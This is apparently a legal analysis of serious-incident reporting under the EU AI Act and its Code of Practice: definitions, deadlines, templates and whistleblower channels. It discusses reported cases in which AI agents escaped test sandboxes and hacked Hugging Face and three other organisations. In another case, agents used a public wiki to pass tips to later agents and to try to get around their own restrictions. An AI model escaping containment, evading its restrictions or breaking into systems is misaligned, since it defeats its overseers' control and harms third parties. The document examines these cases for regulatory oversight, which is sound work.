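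The whistleblower tool that the AI Office launched on 24 November 2025 allows anonymity, but it is for people with a professional connection to a model provider, or to a provider of AI systems that the Office supervises. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, mentions employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can attach documents and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names.

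This tool is best suited to reporting what only insiders know, such as a manager closing incident files without reporting them or telling staff not to ask customers for details. AIWI supports whistleblowers in the AI industry and advised on the tool's policies. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) explains that a whistleblower does not need definite proof of a violation. AIWI also says that suppliers can use the tool. An engineer at an app maker might qualify through work with the model's provider, but would usually know more about faults in the app than about the provider's internal decisions.

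The AI Office's whistleblower tool is too slow for urgent warnings. Whistleblowers receive confirmation within seven working days, learn within fourteen whether the Office is competent to handle the report, and normally get feedback on follow-up measures within three months. The Office may act sooner but has not committed to doing so. Since 2 August 2026, the EU directive that protects whistleblowers from retaliation has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. According to AIWI, this protection covers people whose contracts fall under EU law, so an engineer in California would have to rely mainly on confidentiality and American law.

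A patient might turn to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which accepts complaints from any person or organisation. The tool covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises, so a complaint about an independent company's hospital app would have to go to a national authority. It also excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so the patient could not use it to accuse the model's provider of failing to report. None of these three channels lets a user simply tell the AI Office that a model has caused harm. A signatory that relied on them to satisfy Measure 9.1 would be directing most people to channels not meant for their reports.

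### Contract terms that could close the gaps

Signatories can ask by contract for information that the Code does not entitle them to. In the allergy case, three terms would have preserved the evidence:

1. The app stores the identification number of each request, and the model version, alongside the answer.
2. The app maker informs the model's provider within two days of learning of possible serious harm, and includes the number.
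3. The provider then suspends deletion of the matching record.

The hospital complained on 15 March, so the provider would have known by 17 March, two weeks before the deletion date. It could have compared the text it received with the summary it returned, and seen the same day whether the model had dropped the allergy. The notice would not have needed the patient's name or notes, but without the identification number the provider would have had to search the app maker's traffic for one unnamed patient.

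These terms would not be enough if the hospital had insisted on a service that keeps no text. The app maker, or preferably the hospital, would then have to keep the text for a limited time, perhaps 90 days, and the provider would have to keep the same model version available. They could resubmit the notes 100 times and count how often the summary omitted the allergy. If it did so 30 times, the model was probably at fault, but even no omissions would not rule the model out, because more than a third of such tests would miss a fault that occurs once in 100 summaries. Some hospitals may refuse to allow even this copy, since they chose the service to limit the number of places where patients' notes are stored.

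Data protection law also limits what the companies can share. Health data have special protection in the EU, and an app maker that handles them on a hospital's behalf needs the hospital's agreement to send them to anyone else. The hospital's contract with the app maker therefore needs a matching term. The provider's duty to report under Article 55 does not by itself entitle it to the patient's file. Under Measure 9.2, signatories redact their reports as far as other EU law requires, so a useful report can leave out the patient's identity. The provider may need only a short extract with the names removed to investigate.

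Confidentiality clauses can block an incident notice. The hospital's contract may forbid the app maker to discuss patients' cases, or the model provider's contract may forbid customers to disclose faults in the model. Both contracts could make an exception for serious incidents and for communication with the authorities. App makers may still hesitate, because the provider often sells competing products and an incident report can reveal how the app works. The provider could promise to use the information only to investigate incidents and reduce risk. The Code gives outside evaluators similar protection for their test results, but for information from app makers it has only a recital on protecting sensitive information in such agreements.

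Fear of liability is harder to remove. Under the Code's recitals, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the companies could agree the same between themselves. But their agreement would not stop an injured patient from using the notice as evidence against the app maker. A large contractual penalty for late notice might make matters worse, since an employee who discovered an old incident would have a reason to keep quiet. It would be more sensible to require prompt notice and penalize only deliberate concealment.

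A provider can put these terms into its standard conditions for API customers, most of whom are too small to negotiate. A large cloud host can negotiate, and the terms would work only if the host also imposed them on its own customers. The provider could make compliance easier with a reporting function that automatically attaches the request number and model version. The Code's examples of safety mitigations include tools that other companies can use to reduce systemic risk.

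For downloadable models, the provider could make incident notices a condition of the licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a condition would probably mean that the licence no longer counted as free and open-source. The provider of a systemic-risk model would lose no exemptions under the Act, because such models do not qualify for the open-source exemptions. But the condition might deter developers who prefer fewer conditions. The provider would also struggle to enforce it against people it cannot identify, and could not switch off their copies if they ignored it.

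## Deciding whether an event is a reportable serious incident

A provider that learns of harm in a product built on its model has to decide whether Article 55 requires a report. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, lists them:

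1. a death, or serious damage to someone's health;
2. disruption to the management or running of critical infrastructure, if it is both serious and irreversible;
3. an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider can apply the definition by checking, in order, whether one of these harms has happened, whether the model led to it, and how strong the evidence for that link is.

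### Harm, link and evidence

Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. A power cut that ends after an hour probably doesn't qualify, but if it stops somebody's ventilator and the patient dies, the death does. Article 3(49) sets no such threshold for fundamental rights, so one unlawful rejection by a recruitment tool could qualify on a literal reading. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk AI systems would count only significant, large-scale interference with these rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

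The Act does not define "property", so it is unclear whether the term covers data, which is what AI agents mostly damage. An agent that deletes all of a company's code may ruin the company without damaging any physical object. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability lists the destruction of data separately from damage to property, which suggests that EU legislators do not automatically treat data as property. But that directive governs compensation, while incident reporting exists to inform the AI Office. Excluding data from "property" would keep a typical kind of damage by agents out of the reports.

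The link between model and harm is direct when the model's own output or action does the damage, as when a coding agent wipes a server. It is indirect when a person or another system comes in between. In the hospital example, the app leaves out the allergy, but a doctor prescribes the penicillin. The link is also indirect when a criminal has a model write malicious software and uses it to shut down a clinic. The model may have worked exactly as its user wanted, but the definition still covers this case because it includes an "incident" as well as a malfunction.

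Neither the Act nor the Code sets a limit on how indirect the link between a model and a harm can be. If a criminal used the model only to correct the spelling of a ransom note, the attack would have happened the same way without it. A provider could reasonably ask whether the model made the harm materially more likely or worse. Without such a limit, the provider of a popular chatbot would have to report thousands of crimes in which its model made no material difference.

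Several AI systems can also cause harm together. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) gives the example of pricing programs in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another until prices rose, without explicit coordination. The paper criticises the draft guidance for high-risk systems for assuming one system and one cause. Article 3(49) itself does not require a single cause, so two or more providers may each have to report the same event.

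Under Measure 9.3, a signatory should report once it has established that its model's involvement led to the harm, or suspects this "with reasonable likelihood". The Code gives no percentage, but the standard is probably lower than "more likely than not". Suppose a hospital's network fails after an agent changes the settings. The agent switched between three companies' models, and the logs show only that one of the three issued the faulty command. Each model then has about a one-in-three chance of being responsible. If the standard were "more likely than not", none of the three companies would have to report the failure, even though one of their models caused it.

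This lower standard applies only to causation. A provider that does not know whether anyone was harmed has to find out, and a provider that avoids asking is not keeping track of incidents as Article 55 requires.

The table applies the three steps to invented events:

| Event | Listed harm | Link to the model | Evidence | Report under Article 55? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital app omits an allergy and the patient nearly dies | Serious harm to health | Indirect, through the doctor | The model omits the allergy in 30 of 100 repeat tests | Yes |
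| A customer's agent deletes a firm's code and its backups | Serious harm to property, if data count as property | Direct | The agent's log | Probably |
| A chatbot gives a student the wrong date for an exam | None | Direct | The conversation | No |
| An agent enters a water plant's controls, but an operator stops it before it changes anything | None | Direct | The plant's log | No, but the event is a near miss under the Code |
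| Thieves copy the model's parameters from the provider's servers | None until somebody uses the copy, unless the theft itself counts as harm to property | The model is what they stole | Security logs | Doubtful, although the Code sets a deadline for it |

Article 55 requires providers to document serious incidents. A careful provider also keeps a short record of each event it decides not to report, with the date, the step at which it ruled the event out and the name of the person who decided. An assessor should ask for these records. If a company has rejected 40 events because the harm was "not serious", the records show how severe it thinks harm must be to count as serious.

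### A definition written for AI systems

The Commission has not explained how a definition that covers incidents of an "AI system" applies to a duty for model providers. Its September 2025 draft guidance (published by Diritto Bancario as *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025*) covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes the Article 55 duty.

On a strict reading, an event is a serious incident only if an AI system failed or was involved in the harm, and the model's provider reports the model's role in it. This excludes fewer events than one might expect, because a model can do very little until it is built into a system with other software. An agent in a laboratory also counts as an AI system, because the Act's definition does not require a system to be sold.

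On a wider reading, "AI system" here includes the model itself. Article 55(1)(c) applies only to model providers, so it would be odd if it excluded events that involve a model alone. Recital 115 supports this reading because it calls for a report where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", as quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*. However, the recital cannot override the definition.

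The choice of reading matters mainly when someone steals a model's parameters, because no AI system has necessarily malfunctioned. Even on the wider reading, the provider would need to identify one of the four harms.

### Cybersecurity breaches

Measure 9.3 gives signatories five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters. Article 3(49) does not list such breaches. Under the Code's chapter, the Act's definitions prevail over the chapter's own wording, so it is unclear whether signatories must report a breach that causes none of the four harms.

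A provider could argue that the five-day limit sets only how quickly a serious incident must be reported. The limit would then apply to breaches that also cause a listed harm, such as an attack that destroys expensive machinery, and would replace the fifteen days that signatories otherwise have for serious harm to property. This reading is consistent with the Act's definition and still gives the limit a purpose. The measure's place in Commitment 9, which covers only serious incidents, also supports it.

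The AI Office could answer that signatories promised more than the Act requires. The Act's definition of a serious incident prevails over the Code's, but Article 3 doesn't define a "serious cybersecurity breach", so the Code's definition of that term stands. Parameter theft seldom causes death or property damage within days, so the Code's example would have little use if a listed harm had to occur before an event became reportable.

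A bad breach will often involve a listed harm anyway. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and an attack that exposes thousands of medical records may well involve an infringement of the law that protects it. An attack can also damage equipment.

The narrow reading is the safer guide to what the Commission could punish, because fines depend on the Act, so it is the relevant one for providers that have not signed the Code. For signatories, the broader reading fits the Code better, and reporting has few drawbacks for them. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Commission, too, has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A signatory that relies on the narrow reading to avoid filing a report risks a dispute over whether it has kept its commitment.

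### Near misses

A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act does not mention near misses, but three measures of the Code do. Under Measure 2.1, signatories use information about near misses to identify systemic risks. Near misses can also be a reason to reassess the Framework under Measure 1.3 or to update the Model Report under Measure 7.6.

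None of these measures requires a separate incident report. The AI Office may still learn of a near miss from updated Model Reports, but later than it would from an incident report, and in a document about the model as a whole. In the water-plant example, the operator who stopped the agent might warn the authorities long before the model's provider did.

The Code doesn't specify how close an event must come to disaster to be reportable. An agent one command away from opening a plant's valve came close, while an agent that only read the plant's public website did not. For cases in between, a signatory could count the safeguards that were still working and ask whether any of them worked only by luck, for example because an operator happened to look at the screen at the right moment.

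*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses. The difficulty is that agents carrying out millions of tasks will produce many small escapes and errors. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) suggest limiting the reporting burden with measures such as periodic reports and anonymous summaries of several events at once. They would still have companies report the theft of a model or a loss of control, even when no harm has followed.

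### Models that are not yet on the market

Commitment 9 covers serious incidents along "the entire model lifecycle". Under the Commission's guidelines, the lifecycle starts with the large initial training run, so it includes testing before release. Whether the Act also covers incidents before release is disputed, and a commitment in the Code cannot extend the Act.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the reporting duty applies only to providers of models already on the market. There would then be no clear way to report incidents in earlier tests to the AI Office, even though companies test dangerous abilities most intensively before release.

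Other parts of the Act support wider coverage. Recital 115 mentions a model's development as well as its use. A provider may have to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model before training ends, so some duties can start before release. Recital 97 supports both sides. It says that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but that models a company uses solely for research and development before release should not.

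The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An unplanned escape in which an agent breaks into another company's systems does not fit that definition well, even though it happens in the real world.

The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including tests like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, "might" count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Recital 97 partly supports this, because it exempts purely internal use only if that use is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's answer did not give companies enough legal certainty. Risto Uuk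 of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot become a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment.

The exemption clearly covers an experiment that affects nobody outside the laboratory. The case for applying it is much weaker when an agent damages another company's systems, because that company bears the same loss whether or not the model was on sale. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a signatory should treat such an event as reportable if it meets the other tests.

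### The Hugging Face breach

The most prominent case so far began on 9 July 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. Agents looking for the answers to the test escaped from their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

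Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had already informed law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). In its statement, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable prerelease model" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). For the evaluation, OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse cyber tasks.

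This statement is sufficient evidence of a direct link, because OpenAI confirms that the models' agents carried out the attack themselves.

The harm is harder to establish. Nobody died or fell ill. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attack led to no theft of customer data, so there is little sign of an infringement of fundamental-rights law. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from another EU law, which covers systems necessary for an essential service. A platform for AI developers might qualify under a broad reading, but Hugging Face contained the intrusion, so the disruption was hardly irreversible. That leaves serious harm to property. Hugging Face had to clean up compromised systems, though Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited.

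The OECD page classifies the breach as an incident, but this is weak evidence for a duty to report, because a machine generated the page's text and the OECD's definition of an ordinary AI incident does not require serious harm. The Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach fits the case much better, since it expressly includes cyberattacks.

### What OpenAI told the AI Office, and when

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Hugging Face had published its account on 16 July, so for OpenAI "public" most likely refers to the announcement of 21 July. Financial Express describes these briefings as voluntary. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*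 stated that OpenAI had reported the breach to the AI Office. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI first briefed the officials informally and later filed a formal report, but the date of that report is not public.

The Code's five-day limit would have ended on Saturday 25 July if counted from Monday 20 July, the day before OpenAI's announcement. A briefing before the announcement would have met this limit if it contained what the Code requires of a first report. If OpenAI sent the formal report only on 31 July, for example, it would have missed the five-day limit but met the fifteen-day limit for serious harm to property, which ended on 4 August. Whether the report was late could therefore depend on how the AI Office classified the breach.

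### Was a report obligatory?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. This case may differ from later ones mainly because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol. According to European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, that model is a released product available in Europe, so its provider already had a duty to report serious incidents. The August 2027 deadline for older models does not apply, because GPT-5.6 was launched in July 2026, according to DW.

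Versions from the same large training run count as one model, and a released model remains on the market even if its provider also runs it internally without filters. This weakens one objection OpenAI could raise, that customers never had the version it tested. According to Arnold and Llerena, the company had turned off the filters that block high-risk cyber activity. OpenAI could have a better objection if the public launch came after 9 July, because the model was then not yet on the market when the evaluation began.

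If a later escape involved only an unreleased model from a new training run, the provider could rely on Article 2(8), and the AI Office would have to show that internal testing counted as placing the model on the market. An escape that caused no serious harm could also fall outside the Act.

Küsters, by contrast, thinks the July breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. This argument is strong for the prerelease model, but it does not address the released model that took part. He calls on the Commission to clarify, either in the Code or in guidance on Article 55, how companies should report incidents that occur in prerelease tests.

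The Commission seems to want to keep the question open. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from the laboratory. According to Hardwareluxx's summary of the report, a Commission official disagreed with experts who think the exemption covers such cases, and said the Act can apply if a model escapes and this affects the EU market.

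As a signatory, OpenAI had good reason to treat the breach as reportable under the Code. A legal duty to report under the Act is arguable but less certain, at least as much because it is unclear whether the breach caused one of the four harms as because it is unclear whether the model had been placed on the market. Most of the public debate has been about the market question, under Article 2(8), but even if a released model had done all the damage, its provider would have had to explain which of the four harms had occurred.

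American law creates a similar problem. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, and the fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to GovAI, California's officials decided that the breach did not meet the state's threshold.

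### The wiki edits and the RubyGems case

Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for programmers, as a message board between 11 May and 2 July 2026. Four security researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The agents stored results there and left tips for later agents. In some cases they also tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site.

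OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had written to several public websites. It disputes some of the researchers' interpretations, according to Bénin Web TV's *L’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks.

Hennis tests the case against all four harms and finds none that clearly applies. Nobody was injured, no critical infrastructure failed, and he considers posts on a dormant wiki far from serious harm to property. He is probably right about the Act. Under the Code, the attempts to exploit security flaws might count as a serious cybersecurity breach if they succeeded and caused real damage. Otherwise, the strongest case is for treating the episode as information about the risk of losing control, which signatories must assess continuously whether or not anyone has been harmed.

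Press reports disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki. On 7 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. ABC Color and Bénin Web TV understood the report to be about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv said that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki.

Regnier's remarks, as ABC Color quotes them, are consistent with both versions. He said that the Commission was fully aware of "the incident", but when he mentioned the report he did not say which incident it was about. It may have been about Hugging Face, which would explain the contradiction. If so, Hennis's second article is wrong to treat the filing as an example of a company reporting more than the law requires.

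Euractiv's account of a further case is better supported, because a Commission spokesman confirmed it. Independent researchers claimed that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. The AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

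If OpenAI's account is correct, no listed harm occurred and it had nothing to report. The event might have been only a near miss even if the researchers are correct. Euractiv suspects that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" narrowly, which would be consistent with the company reporting the Hugging Face breach but not the others. The Act allows a narrow interpretation, but that interpretation means the AI Office must rely on outsiders to learn about smaller cases.

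### Anthropic's July disclosures

On 30 July Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Hardwareluxx, the company found the cases by reviewing more than 140,000 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and discovered that a configuration error had left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet.

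Somebody had left the connection open, but the models' actions still led to the intrusions, so the human error does not remove the link to the models. The assessment has to establish separately, for each of the three organisations, whether a listed harm followed and which models were on the market at the time. An unauthorised login that changed nothing would be difficult to call serious harm to property, but the destruction of a production database might qualify.

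The cases compare as follows:

| Case | How it came to light | Strongest argument for a report | Main doubt | What the Commission received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI later identified its models | A cyberattack under the Code, with a released model involved | Whether the harm was serious under Article 3(49) | An early briefing and a report, on an unknown date |
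| DseWiki | Outside researchers and Reuters | Possible exploitation of security flaws | No clear listed harm | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers | An alleged attempt to exploit a flaw | OpenAI could not confirm the attempt | No formal report by 18 September |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic's review of its own test runs | Unauthorised access to three organisations | The harm in each case, and whether each model was on the market | A briefing before publication; incident reports, according to Virkkunen in November |

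## Writing and filing the reports on time

Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, a signatory sends the AI Office a first report on a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. It sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. National authorities receive the same reports where they are also responsible. For providers that have not signed, the only deadline is the Act's "without undue delay". The related recital, *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events for providers* (ai-act-law.eu), gives no number of days either.

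### Two, five, ten or fifteen days

The right-hand column shows the last day for the first report if the signatory learns of its model's involvement on Monday 1 March 2027.

| What the model's involvement led to | Limit | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Wednesday 3 March |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of the model's parameters | 5 days | Saturday 6 March |
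| A person's death | 10 days | Thursday 11 March |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |

An indirect link, or a reasonable suspicion of one, is enough. If an incident falls into more than one row, the signatory must meet the shortest time limit.

A signatory has ten days to report a death but only two to report a failed electricity network, so the limits do not follow the gravity of the harm. This is probably because a network failure can spread within hours and an early warning may still contain it. It also often takes longer to find out whether a model contributed to a death. But ten days is a long time if the same fault could kill somebody else. The limits are maximums, and Article 55 still requires signatories to report without undue delay, so a signatory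 that has the facts about a death by the second day should report it then.

A signatory may miss the deadline for its first report "in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define. An attack that has shut down the signatory's own network might qualify, but an unfinished investigation probably would not, because under the Code first reports are expected to have gaps. The exception does not cover updates or the final report.

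According to the Code's recitals, small and medium-sized companies may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but Commitment 9 contains no exemption. It commits signatories to providing resources that match the severity of the incident and the model's part in it. To meet the two-day limit, a signatory probably needs someone on call at weekends with the authority to file.

### When the clock starts

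The period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. In the earlier hospital app example, the reaction happened on 1 March and the model's provider first heard of it on 5 April, so the provider would have until 20 April to report, seven weeks after the harm.

The rule therefore gives companies a reason to learn of incidents slowly, especially because the Code does not specify whose knowledge counts. Suppose a support agent reads a complaint on a Friday and the legal department opens it the following Wednesday. If only the lawyers' knowledge counted, the company would gain five days by passing messages on slowly. Since Commitment 9 requires working processes for tracking incidents, the reporting period should start when the first employee whose job includes handling such messages learns of the incident. A signatory can avoid disputes over this by naming those roles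 in its procedure and recording when each message arrived.

The awareness that starts the reporting clock cannot require certainty, because signatories must report even incidents that they only suspect their model caused, and those reports would have no deadline if the clock started only once there was proof. A company that waits for its engineers to finish their analysis before considering whether its model was the cause is therefore probably using up the time it has to report.

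The AI Office may find it hard to check whether a report was filed on time, because the nine items that the Code requires in a report do not include the date when the signatory became aware of the incident. The Commission's draft *Reporting Template* (2025) for high-risk AI systems has separate fields for the date of the incident, the time of detection and the day the company realised that the incident was reportable. A signatory that wants to prove it reported on time should add the same dates to its report. Outsiders have even less information, since they do not know the date of the OpenAI report that the Commission confirmed in September 2026.

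### The Commission's template, field by field

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It is available as a PDF and a Word file, and the Commission said it aimed to make reporting consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). Providers send the completed report through EU SEND, the Commission's platform for confidential documents. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* requires all providers to use the platform, including those that have not signed the Code. That web page covers only documents for the AI Office, so a signatory needs another way to send reports to any national authority.

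The template's fields, as act legal lists them, match the nine items in Measure 9.2. The initial report needs to cover only the first seven.

Suppose that a customer builds an agent on a signatory's model to test the customer's own network. The agent gets out of that network, breaks into the servers of a firm that runs booking software for clinics, and deletes thousands of appointments. On Monday 1 March 2027 the customer tells the signatory. The firm has backups, so the disruption is not irreversible, and the signatory treats the event as a serious cybersecurity breach with a five-day limit. Its entries could look like this:

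| Field | First report, 6 March | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates, or best estimates | 24 February (estimate) to 1 March | Start corrected to 22 February |
| 2. The harm, and the victims or affected group | 6,200 appointments deleted at 14 clinics; no injuries known | One death |
| 3. The chain of events | The agent found a password in a shared file, logged in and deleted records | How the agent got out of the customer's network |
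| 4. The model involved | Name and exact version | No change |
| 5. Material that shows the model's involvement | The signatory's logs of the agent's requests; the firm's server logs, not yet received | Both sets of logs, now compared |
| 6. What the signatory has done or intends to do | Suspended the account and stopped the deletion of logs on 1 March; new filter planned for 19 March | Filter running, with test results |
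| 7. What it recommends the authorities do | Warn other users of the booking software | Nothing further |
| 8. Root cause analysis | Not yet due | The model's outputs, the inputs behind them and the safeguards that failed |
| 9. Related patterns from monitoring | Not yet due | Three similar attempts in February, which a filter blocked |

Signatories report to the best of their knowledge and must note any information that is missing. For example, they can write "Not known on 6 March; the firm has promised its logs by 12 March", but they cannot leave the box empty. They can adjust the level of detail to the incident's severity, and they redact whatever other EU law protects. In this case the report needs the number of clinics and patients but not the patients' names.

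The commercial name of the model is seldom enough for field 4, because the Code's glossary treats versions with different tools, training or safeguards as versions of the same model, and they may behave quite differently. If the customer had fine-tuned the model, the entry should also include that.

Field 5 requires only a description of the material. The AI Office can formally request the logs later, so the signatory has to keep everything it describes.

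Fields 6 and 7 contain the words "if anything", so a signatory may answer "nothing", though in field 6 that would attract attention. *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's report in September 2026, the Commission's spokesman insisted that the Act requires such notices to be precise and faithful about the proposed measures. Article 55 of the Act is looser, mentioning only "relevant information" and "possible corrective measures", but the remark is still a good guide to how the AI Office will read field 6. The Office can later check a statement such as "a filter for stolen passwords will be running by 19 March", but not "We are strengthening our safeguards".

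Field 8 is the most difficult because a model can respond differently to the same input. The signatory could rerun the agent's task 200 times with the new filter and 200 times without it. If the agent breaks out in 14 runs without the filter and in none with it, the report can include both numbers. Zero failures in 200 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, so the report should not describe the fault as eliminated.

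Field 9 connects the incident to post-market monitoring. The three blocked attempts in February were near misses, and the company did not have to report them separately. The AI Office learns of them only because a serious incident followed and someone at the company noticed the resemblance.

act legal remarks that one would expect the template to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The *Reporting Template* for high-risk systems has such a field, along with one for the expected date of the next report. It also offers "Final (Non-reportable incident)" as a status, for cases in which an investigation finds that there was nothing to report. The Code has no equivalent for a signatory that reports a suspicion and later clears its model. It should file a last report with its reasons anyway, or the AI Office will be left waiting for updates. Until the template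 changes, a short cover note can supply the status, the date of the previous report and the date of the next.

### From the first report to the last

If the signatory files on the last permissible day, the rest of its calendar looks like this:

| Date in 2027 | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The signatory learns that its model was involved in the breach. |
| Saturday 6 March | First report |
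| Saturday 20 March | The signatory learns of a death linked to the model. |
| Tuesday 30 March | Last day to report the death |
| Saturday 3 April | First update |
| Saturday 1 May | Second update |
| Monday 10 May | The signatory resolves the incident. |
| Friday 9 July | Final report |

The due dates for updates are counted from the date the signatory files the first report, not from that report's deadline. If the signatory had filed on 3 March, the updates would have been due on 31 March and 28 April. In each update, the signatory corrects earlier information and adds whatever is available for fields 8 and 9, so a signatory that has finished its root cause analysis by April should include it in the next update rather than wait until July.

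On 20 March a clinic tells the signatory that a patient has died after missing a dialysis session because it was one of the deleted appointments. The ten-day limit runs from when the signatory becomes aware of the model's involvement "in the incident". If the breach and the death were one incident, a literal reading would start the limit on 1 March and end it on 11 March, before the signatory knew about the death. The only workable reading is that the period starts when the signatory learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model's involvement led to the death, so the report is due on 30 March.

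The signatory should not wait until the 3 April update to report the news, because that would be four days late. It can file a new report or send the update early. If it sends the update early, the due date of the next one is unclear, because "at least every four weeks after the initial report" could mean four weeks from the previous update or a fixed schedule counted from the first report. After an early update on 30 March, the next would be due on 27 April on the first reading and 3 April on the second. The signatory can ask the AI Office which reading applies, or send a short note on 3 April as well.

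According to Samwald and colleagues, a serious incident is "resolved" when the signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The words "if possible" allow for harms that cannot be rectified, such as a death, but the signatory still has to deal with the risks. In this case, the signatory closes the account on 1 March and the new filter starts on 19 March, by which time the firm has restored the appointments. If the signatory does not assess until 10 May whether agents in other customers' products could escape in the same way, the incident remains unresolved until that day.

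The signatory itself decides when an incident is resolved. If it declares this too early, it avoids further updates but must produce a full final report within 60 days. If it never does, it avoids the final report but must file an update every four weeks indefinitely. The scheme sensibly makes both choices unattractive. However, the definition of resolution is weak in that it requires the signatory to adopt corrective measures but not to show that they work.

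In the example, 69 days pass between the second update and the final report. The Code requires no report in between, even if the filter fails in June. Article 55 partly fills this gap, since it requires providers to report important new information about a serious incident without undue delay.

### Weekends and holidays

The time limits for incident reports most likely include weekends and holidays, because Measure 9.3 sets them in "days", while Measure 1.4 gives signatories five "business days" to send the AI Office a new Framework. Three of the deadlines in the calendar fall on a Saturday, and one of these, 1 May, is also a public holiday in most of the EU. The ten days for reporting the death include Good Friday and Easter Monday.

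The first report's deadline falls on a Saturday, but a signatory should not count on having until Monday 8 March to file it. A 1971 EU regulation moves deadlines that fall on a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday to the next working day, but it governs acts of the Council and the Commission. Independent experts wrote the Code, and companies sign it voluntarily, so the regulation may not cover it.

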